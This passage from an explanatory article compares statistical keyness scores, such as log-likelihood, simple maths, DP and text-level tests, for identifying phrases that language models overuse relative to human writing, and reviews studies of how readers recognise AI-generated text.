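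Sönning's example shows how much information this discards. He compares the ten invented texts described earlier, in which a word occurs 130 times, with ten reference texts in which it occurs 22 times. The word appears in eight of the first ten texts and five of the second ten. A test that uses only the number of texts containing the word gives a p-value of 0.155, while one that also uses its frequency in each text gives 0.022.

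Text length matters too, as it did for Lee's Korean abstracts. If a word occurs 50 times per million words and its occurrences fall at random, about 2.5% of 500-word texts would contain it, compared with 9.5% of 2,000-word texts. If the model's outputs were the longer ones, the word would seem almost four times as widespread in model text, even though the model and the human writers used it at the same rate. Sönning notes that unequal lengths affect which items pass a fixed cut-off but do not systematically change the order of the list. Cutting all texts to the same length removes the bias, but it also removes any habits that appear only in the part cut off, such as the way a model ends its stories.

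Gries makes a related objection with six occurrences of a word in a corpus of ten parts. In one case, the three largest parts contain two each. In the other, three of the smallest parts contain four, one and one. A count of parts is three both times, although the word is spread more evenly in the first case. He prefers a measure called *deviation of proportions*, or DP:

DP = ½ × Σ |share of the word's occurrences in a part − share of the corpus in that part|

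DP is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 for a very uneven one. Gries's two cases have values of 0.52 and 0.81. But DP is of little use for rare items in thousands of short texts, because 12 occurrences can't reach more than 12 texts. In the running example, it is 0.973 for "tapestry", 0.994 for "barely above a whisper" and 0.999 for "Brannoch".

Scores for phrases, too, can count only the texts that contain a phrase or also count repeats within each text. *Introducing and comparing two techniques for key lexical bundles analysis* presents one of each for multiword phrases: text-dispersion keyness, which counts texts, and a score based on a phrase's mean frequency per text, which includes repeats. The mean gives five uses in one output more weight than one use, so a single very repetitive output can raise the score.

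### Keeping frequency and spread apart

A single score that combines frequency with spread can be the same for two words that differ greatly in both. Gries illustrates this with a common adjustment that multiplies a word's frequency by 1 − DP. In the spoken part of the British National Corpus, "pull" occurs 750 times with a DP of 0.5, and "chairman" occurs 1,939 times with a DP of 0.81. Their adjusted frequencies are almost equal, at 375 and 368, although "pull" is spread much more evenly across the corpus.

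A researcher also cannot infer a word's spread from its frequency. Among words that occur between 2,036 and 5,838 times in that corpus, DP ranges from 0.23 to 0.86.

In his 2025 paper, Gries therefore gives each word three scores:

- *Frequency* is the logarithm of the word's count in the target corpus, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- *Association* measures how far the word's division between the two corpora departs from the division of all words.
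- *Dispersion* is how evenly the word is spread in the target corpus, minus how evenly it is spread in the reference corpus.

Before rescaling, the association score is proportional to the *G*² per occurrence calculated earlier, so it ranks overused words in the same order as the frequency ratio does.

He tried the scores on the academic texts in the Brown Corpus, a million-word collection of American English. Thousands of words had a perfect association score because they occurred only in those texts, including "brucellosis" and "gyro-stabilized". Most were too rare to be useful. Ranking by dispersion instead brought up "results", "such", "may", "relatively" and "method". The top 50 words by *G*² included "staining" and "bronchial", which are real examples of the problem with "Brannoch". They occur 37 and 29 times in the whole corpus, each in a single file.

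Gries judged these lists by how useful the words seemed for academic writing in general, without checking them against an independent list. His argument for separate scores does not depend on that judgment. In a search for tics, separate columns would show that "Brannoch" has a very high ratio but occurs in only three outputs, so a reader could reject it at once. Separate columns do not determine which item to read first, and Gries also describes ways to combine them, using weights the researcher chooses.

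### Tests that treat each text as one observation

Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, measured how much tests based on single words overstate significance. They took the first 2,000 words of each text in a collection of British fiction and randomly assigned 400 of the texts to two groups of 200. They repeated the random assignment 500 times and used six tests to compare the frequencies of 3,302 words between the groups.

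The groups differed only by chance, so a sound test should give a p-value below 0.1 in 10% of the splits, below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. The researchers checked whether each word's 500 p-values followed this pattern.

| Test | What it treats as independent | Words that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | words | 65% |
| Chi-squared | words | 57.6% |
| Inter-arrival time | gaps between a word's occurrences | 16.3% |
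| Welch's t-test | texts | 4.8% |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | texts | 3.6% |
| Bootstrap test | texts | 3.6% |

When single words were shuffled instead of whole texts, log-likelihood gave too many low p-values for only 3.9% of the words, so most of its error comes from the way words cluster in texts. *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora* (Bestgen, 2014) also used resampling and found that chi-squared produces far too many significant results.

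The three best tests start from a word's frequency in each text. Welch's t-test compares the word's average frequency in the two corpora, using a standard error based on how much the frequency varies from text to text. The Wilcoxon test ranks all the texts by the word's frequency and compares the ranks of the two corpora. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples texts from each corpus and counts how often the difference in frequency reverses.

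Log-likelihood can make a difference look significant even when most of the occurrences are in one text. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in fiction by men and 169 times in fiction by women, and log-likelihood gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference. But all 408 uses by men are in one text, while four texts by women contain the name. The p-value is 0.44 with the t-test, 0.19 with the Wilcoxon test and 0.78 with the bootstrap.

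The error in a word's log-likelihood score depends on how the word is spread across texts. This also changes the ranking of the words, so a stricter threshold would not solve the problem.

The text-level tests are less reliable for rare words. For words that occur 20 to 50 times, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test failed the check in nearly half the cases, and the bootstrap did best. Many tics are that rare in a million words of model text. The phrase "barely above a whisper" occurs 12 times, which is below the range that Lijffijt and colleagues tested.

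### A bootstrap over prompts

Counting outputs still treats the three stories about Brannoch as independent, although all three came from one prompt. Egbert, Burch and Biber's *Lexical dispersion and corpus design* found that a word's measured dispersion depends strongly on the chosen units, and recommends units that are meaningful for the research goal. For tics, that unit is usually the prompt, since a tic has to recur in unrelated outputs. The Antislop rule of at least three prompts is a simple cut-off based on this idea.

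A bootstrap over prompts goes further and shows how much an item's rank depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use. Suppose the 2,000 outputs came from 500 different prompts, each used four times. The procedure is:

1. Group the outputs by prompt.
2. Draw 500 prompts at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts will come up more than once and others not at all.
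3. Take all four outputs of each prompt drawn, and take them twice if the prompt came up twice. These outputs form a new model corpus.
4. Draw 20,000 human texts from the human corpus in the same way. If people answered the same prompts, keep their texts with the prompts instead.
5. Compute every item's score and rank again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 1,000 times.
7. For each item, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks, and how often it made the list.

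The prompt that produced "Brannoch" is missing from about 37% of the draws, since (499/500)⁵⁰⁰ is 0.37. In those draws the name has a count of zero and is not on the list. If the occurrences of "tapestry" came from 50 prompts, its count would usually stay between about 43 and 77, so it would nearly always be well above the human rate.

The same draws can produce a p-value. Lijffijt and colleagues calculate the share of draws in which the word is more frequent in each corpus, counting ties as half, and double the smaller share. For "Brannoch", resampling outputs gives a p-value of about 0.05, and resampling prompts gives about 0.37. The test that treated every occurrence as independent gave about 10⁻⁴⁷.

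Resampling does not solve the problem of small human counts. An item with no human occurrences has none in any of the 1,000 draws, so the draws don't reflect the uncertainty about its true human rate. For "barely above a whisper", the single human text may be drawn zero, one, two or more times. With 12 model occurrences and 0.5 added to every count, the ratio would be 250 if the text is drawn zero times, 83 if once and 50 if twice. The item's range of ranks will be wide, which is appropriate given so little human evidence.

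The method also needs many prompts, and it can't cover kinds of writing that no prompt asked for. *Marked Pedagogies* used 600 essays but only two essay prompts, one about community service and one about a landform on Mars. When the researchers analysed the two sets separately, the top words overlapped by 63–72% for attributes such as achievement and motivation, but by only 24–38% for attributes such as race and gender. They note that many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms. The mismatch therefore matters less for their themes than it would for a list of particular tics. More essays on the same two subjects would not show which words recur on a third, so someone looking for tics usually learns more by adding prompts than by sampling the same ones again.

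## Why the scores produce different lists, and which lists hold up

The table shows how six of the scores from earlier sections rank the six items of the running example, with 1 for the highest. The z-scores use the pooled prior of 1,000,000 pseudo-words.

| Item | Difference of frequencies | Frequency ratio, zeros replaced by 0.5 | Simple maths, *k* = 1 | Simple maths, *k* = 100 | Log-likelihood | z-score |
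|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| "crucial" | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "tapestry" | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| "Brannoch" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| "lanthanum" | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

"The" ranks anywhere from first to last, depending on the score. No score puts the three tics ("crucial", "tapestry" and "barely above a whisper") in the first three places, although simple maths with *k* = 100 comes close, ranking them first, second and fourth. All six scores rank "Brannoch" above "barely above a whisper" because they use its 45 occurrences without adjusting for the fact that only three outputs contain it.

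### Size of the excess and amount of data

The frequency ratio ignores the amount of data, which is why "lanthanum", with two occurrences, ranks above "tapestry", with 80.

For fixed corpus sizes, the difference of frequencies and log-likelihood both equal a word's total count across the two corpora multiplied by a factor that depends only on its frequency ratio. The total count of "the" is 678 times that of "crucial". In the difference of frequencies, the factor for "crucial" is only about 47 times the factor for "the", so "the" ranks first. In log-likelihood, it is about 1,300 times as large, so "crucial" ranks above "the".

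The z-score takes far more calculation than plain subtraction but gives almost the same order, with only the first two items swapped.

As *k* grows, simple maths ranks words less by ratio and more by difference, which moves "crucial" from fourth place to first.

Evert's conservative log ratio would put the three tics second, third and fourth, behind "Brannoch", as simple maths does with *k* = 1.

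### Mapping the scores

A graph can show these preferences for all possible counts at once. The horizontal axis shows the human count and the vertical axis shows the model count, both on logarithmic scales, so each step multiplies the count by ten. Lines connect the points that have the same score, like contour lines on a map. Evert drew graphs of this kind for several scores, using two corpora of 100 million words each.

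The lines for the frequency ratio are parallel diagonals. If people use one word ten times as often as another, the model must also use it ten times as often for the two words to have the same ratio. The lines for log-likelihood are almost flat at low human counts and then bend upwards, but for common words they stay far below the diagonals.

The next table shows, for three of these lines in the running example, how often the model would have to use a word for that word to get the same score as "tapestry".

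| Human count | Frequency ratio of 30 | Simple maths score of 20.3 (*k* = 1) | Log-likelihood of 202 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 23 | 46 |
| 20 ("tapestry") | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 1,040 | 193 |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 102,000 | 6,100 |

A word that people use 50,000 times has the same log-likelihood score as "tapestry" if the model uses it 6,100 times. Its frequency ratio would be 1.22, and few readers would notice the excess. A word that people use twice reaches that score if the model uses it 46 times, a ratio of about 230.

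The right-hand side of the map matters most for function words. The lines for log-likelihood and for the difference of frequencies approach the line of equal use there, so a common enough word can reach almost any score even if the model uses it only slightly more often than people do. The lines for simple maths and the conservative log ratio instead approach a diagonal that marks a fixed ratio of model use to human use. However common a word is, it can't have a simple maths score of 20 unless the model uses it at least 20 times as often as people do.

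The map also shows why a significance filter does little to improve the frequency ratio. The filter removes the corner where both counts are low but leaves the diagonals in the rest of the map unchanged.

Evert also compared the 250 highest-ranked keywords under four measures, using data from an earlier study. The list for the conservative log ratio overlapped well with those for the established measures, and its keywords were neither extremely common nor extremely rare. This supports Evert's description of the score as a compromise. It does not show that the list is more accurate, because a list can overlap with flawed lists by sharing their errors.

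### Tests of the lists

To judge which list is better, researchers need a standard that is independent of the scores. *Exploring Measures of Distinctiveness* argues that people cannot create this standard by annotating words, because a word is distinctive only in relation to two whole corpora. Studies comparing keyness scores have therefore used various substitutes.

One study compared log-likelihood with the odds ratio to see what kind of research each list would suit. It used both scores to compare advance-fee scams, which promise the victim a fortune in return for a payment, with the British National Corpus, and research articles in applied linguistics with articles from other disciplines. Both scores found words that reflected the texts' subject matter. Log-likelihood favoured words that are fairly common in general use, which help to describe a genre. The odds ratio favoured more specialized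 words, which suit critical studies of the ideas behind particular texts.

These results fit the maps, but usefulness for linguistic research is a poor standard for identifying tics. A specialized word from a scam can be useful to linguists even if it appears in only a few messages, but a tic has to recur in unrelated outputs.

Paquot and Bestgen, in *Distinctive words in academic writing*, used a closer standard. They wanted words that academics in many fields use, such as "assume", "establish" and "indicate". They used log-likelihood, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test to compare 501 academic texts with 432 literary ones. Both groups came from the British National Corpus and contained about 15 million words each. Their criteria included how many keywords each test found, how many were on all three lists, and how frequent and widespread those words were.

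They illustrate the ranks in the Wilcoxon test with a word that occurs 10, 5, 5, 1 and 100 times in the five sections of one corpus and 2, 1, 0 and 1 times in the four sections of another. The section with 100 occurrences gets rank 9, the same rank it would get with 11. A log-likelihood calculation uses the first corpus's total of 121 occurrences, 100 of which come from that section. Sönning cites the study as one of several in which tests that treat whole texts as the unit did better than tests that treat every word as independent.

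The largest of these evaluations is Sönning's own. Sönning tested 32 measures on the Corpus of Contemporary American English, comparing research articles with fiction. The standard was Magali Paquot's Academic Keyword List, a published vocabulary list. The procedure was:

1. Take the 700 verbs that occur more than 10 times per million words in the research articles. Paquot's list contains 223 of them.
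2. Divide the corpus into 100 subsets, each with about 260 research articles and 260 fiction texts.
3. Rank the 700 verbs in each subset with each measure.
4. Calculate the *coverage*, which is the share of the 223 listed verbs that appear in the top 223 places.
5. Calculate the *reliability*, which is roughly the average correlation between the rankings from different subsets.

A random order would have a coverage of about 0.32, since 223 is 32% of 700, and the worst measure did no better, at 0.30. About 80% of the 47 published keyword studies that Sönning reviewed ranked words by log-likelihood, but it had a median coverage of only 0.48 and a reliability of 0.81. The Wilcoxon test had a coverage of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.93. The difference between the shares of texts that contain a word did almost as well, with 0.75 and 0.92.

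Some of the results surprised Sönning. Differences had better coverage than ratios, both for frequencies and for shares of texts. The crudest measure of spread, the share of texts that contain a word, performed best, possibly because a small change in the number of occurrences seldom changes whether a text contains the word. Frequencies from the pooled corpus also worked better than averages of each text's frequency, perhaps because an average gives short texts, whose frequencies are noisy, as much weight as long ones.

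Sönning acknowledges that the standard may have unfairly favoured the difference measures. Paquot used both frequency and spread to compile the list, and a difference in frequency partly reflects how common a word is. In Sönning's data, the frequency difference had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the word's frequency in academic writing, compared with 0.01 for the ratio.

The restriction to fairly common verbs matters even more for anyone looking for tics, because it kept "the", "Brannoch" and "lanthanum" out of the test, and these words cause most of the errors in the running example. The difference of frequencies did well partly because the test excluded "the", which it could otherwise have ranked first.

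The texts also averaged about 5,000 words, ten times the length of the outputs in the running example, and Sönning recommends further tests on much shorter ones. The *probability of superiority* shows why length matters. It is a readable form of the Wilcoxon test: the chance that a random text from one corpus uses a word at a higher rate than a random text from the other, with ties counted as half. For "tapestry" it is only about 51%, because in most pairs of 500-word texts neither contains the word, so they tie. For "the" it would be about 63% if the occurrences fell at random, which would rank "the" above every tic in the example.

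The difference in shares of texts works better here. It is 2.7 percentage points for "tapestry", 0.6 for "barely above a whisper", 0.15 for "Brannoch", 0.05 for "lanthanum" and zero for "the". If each text that contains "crucial" uses it twice, the figure for "crucial" is 8.75, and all three tics rank above the other three items. Log-likelihood computed on numbers of texts has the same advantage, but it performed considerably worse than the plain difference in Sönning's test. Pojanapunya notes in *Comparing Frequency and Dispersion Keywords* that earlier research on keywords based on spread usually used hundreds of texts and a much larger reference corpus, so the method's value for small corpora is uncertain.

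### Tests designed for tics

Researchers can test a score for tics without an academic word list by planting phrases for it to find. They could randomly divide a human corpus in half, insert 50 phrases into one half at chosen rates, and count how many of them each score ranks in its top 50. The two halves otherwise differ only by chance, so any other phrase in the top 50 is a false positive. The test is only as realistic as the planted phrases. If researchers spread them evenly over the texts, the test won't show how the scores treat names such as "Brannoch", which cluster in a few texts.

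Another method is to draw up each list from the outputs for half of the prompts, then measure the same items in the *held-out* outputs for the other half. Of the three items that the frequency ratio ranks highest, only "barely above a whisper" would probably recur. The held-out outputs also give a fairer estimate of each item's ratio, because the researcher did not choose the item for having a high count in them.

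Checking against the held-out half of the outputs would not rule out "the", because its small excess would probably recur there. The test therefore also needs a minimum ratio.

### Whether readers notice the same phrases

A phrase can be a tic without anyone noticing it. Suppose someone reads 100 of the model's 500-word outputs, and compare what they would see with the same amount of human writing:

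| Item | Expected in 100 model outputs | Expected in 50,000 words of human text |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3,000 | 2,750 |
| "crucial" | 20 | 2.5 |
| "tapestry" | 3 | 0.1 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 0.6 | 0.005 |

"Barely above a whisper" has the highest ratio of the four, but this reader would probably never see it. "Crucial" has a much lower ratio but would appear in perhaps one output in five or six. So neither the ratio nor the difference alone is likely to predict what a reader notices. Readers may also notice a striking phrase after fewer repetitions than a plain one.

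Most people do not reliably recognize model text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-presentations 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. It also reports that people who use language models for writing every day do far better and can point to specific signs.

A program could count some of those signs. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), experienced users explained why they thought an article was human or machine-written. They mentioned sentence structure in 35.9% of cases, including frequent use of "not only ... but also" and lists of three items. They mentioned grammar and punctuation in 24.8% and tone in 9.3%. One participant became certain that an article was AI-generated when it mentioned an expert called Dr. Emily Carter. Models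 overuse that name, as they do "Elara", and the participant had evidently seen it in many unrelated texts.

Other readers disagree about the signs of AI writing. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 students in Vermont and collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark articles as AI-generated. The students took a neutral, unemotional style as a sign of AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the study covers fewer independent judgments than the number of tags suggests.

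Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that readers often react when a text doesn't match what they expect in that setting. This is another reason to use a reference corpus of the same genre as the model's output, since a promotional phrase that seems normal in an advertisement can seem out of place in an encyclopedia.

Readers also differ when they judge the same texts. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had professional copy-editors read news articles and short answers to search queries. The editors decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted the passages they thought had problems. Three editors judged a shared set of 45 articles and 10 answers.

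The researchers measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For the three pairs of editors, it was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, the editors called 36% of the articles slop. Two people who each applied the label to 36% of the articles at random would agree on about 54% of them, and these editors did little better. A second statistic, which depends less on how common the label is, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21.

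The editors agreed more about where the problems were. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. The researchers did not correct these figures for chance agreement, and they measured overlap in articles by paragraph, so two editors could highlight different phrases in the same paragraph and still count as agreeing. Even so, asking readers to mark passages seems a better way to collect their opinions about tics than asking them to judge the whole text.

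Slop also covers more than overused vocabulary. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 experts to define it. Nine mentioned irrelevant content and seven mentioned repetition, but only one mentioned needlessly complex words. When they tried to predict the editors' verdicts automatically, features of sentence structure worked better than features of vocabulary. The best result was 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vocabulary features were general measures and did not include a list of phrases that models overuse, so the result is little evidence for or against any particular keyness score.

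*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analysed 25 million comments from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, comparing comments that had drawn an accusation of AI use with similar comments that had not. The features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human-written comments readers accused. The researchers interpret many accusations as a way of policing who belongs in a discussion.

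This finding concerns only false accusations against people. Readers may still correctly notice tics in text that a model wrote, and human comments may contain too few tics to affect accusations. But the finding does mean that researchers should not use accusations as a standard for choosing a score.

None of these studies compares a keyness ranking with the phrases readers notice. To do that, a researcher could ask people to read a series of model outputs and highlight every phrase that seems overused. Each person would need to read many outputs, because nobody can tell from a single text that a phrase recurs across outputs. The researcher could then calculate how often readers highlight each phrase when it appears, and compare those rates with each score's ranking to see which score best predicts what readers notice. Including human texts that contain the same phrases would show whether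 readers highlight a phrase because of the phrase itself or because of a general suspicion of AI.

### Choosing a score for a purpose

Sönning recommends deciding which properties a keyword should have before choosing a formula. For a list of academic verbs to teach to students, he suggests ranking the verbs separately by four properties and taking a weighted average of the ranks. The weights are 35% for frequency in academic writing, 30% for spread across academic texts, 25% for how far the frequency exceeds that in a reference corpus, and 10% for how far the spread does. These weights suit students, who need common words. Someone looking for tics would use human text as the reference corpus and give the last two properties much more weight, since a word that people use just as often cannot be a tic.

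For a list of phrases to inspect, the conservative log ratio is a good first choice because it ranks both function words and poorly supported items low. It works best on counts of the outputs or prompts that contain each phrase. Simple maths with a small *k* is easier to compute and also ranks the tics fairly high, but it requires a separate check of how many prompts produced each item. Since people will read the examples, missing a real tic is usually worse than including a few false ones, so it is worth looking separately at rare phrases that have high ratios but too few occurrences to score well.

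The difference of frequencies is more useful for measuring how much text is affected. The model uses "crucial" 350 more times per million words than people do, which is about one extra use in every six outputs of 500 words. For "tapestry" it is one in 34, and for "barely above a whisper" one in 168. Replacing "crucial" half the time would therefore change far more outputs than removing the other two completely. The difference in shares of texts directly measures how many more outputs contain the item at all. With either score, the researcher should first exclude words with a low ratio, or "the" will dominate the result.

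To compare models, researchers need a score that does not grow with the amount of text, such as the frequency ratio. Log-likelihood, the z-score and the conservative log ratio suit only comparisons with the same amount of text from each model.

For this purpose, the researcher should fix the list of phrases in advance, as *SlopBench* does, and report each model's rate with a margin of error from resampling the prompts. If the list comes from one model's output, that model will tend to look worse than the others, because the researcher chose phrases that are common in its output. Juzek's rankings differed considerably between companies' models, so a list based on one model could also miss many phrases that another model overuses. A fairer method would take the same number of phrases from each model, and use one set of outputs to choose them and another to compare the models.
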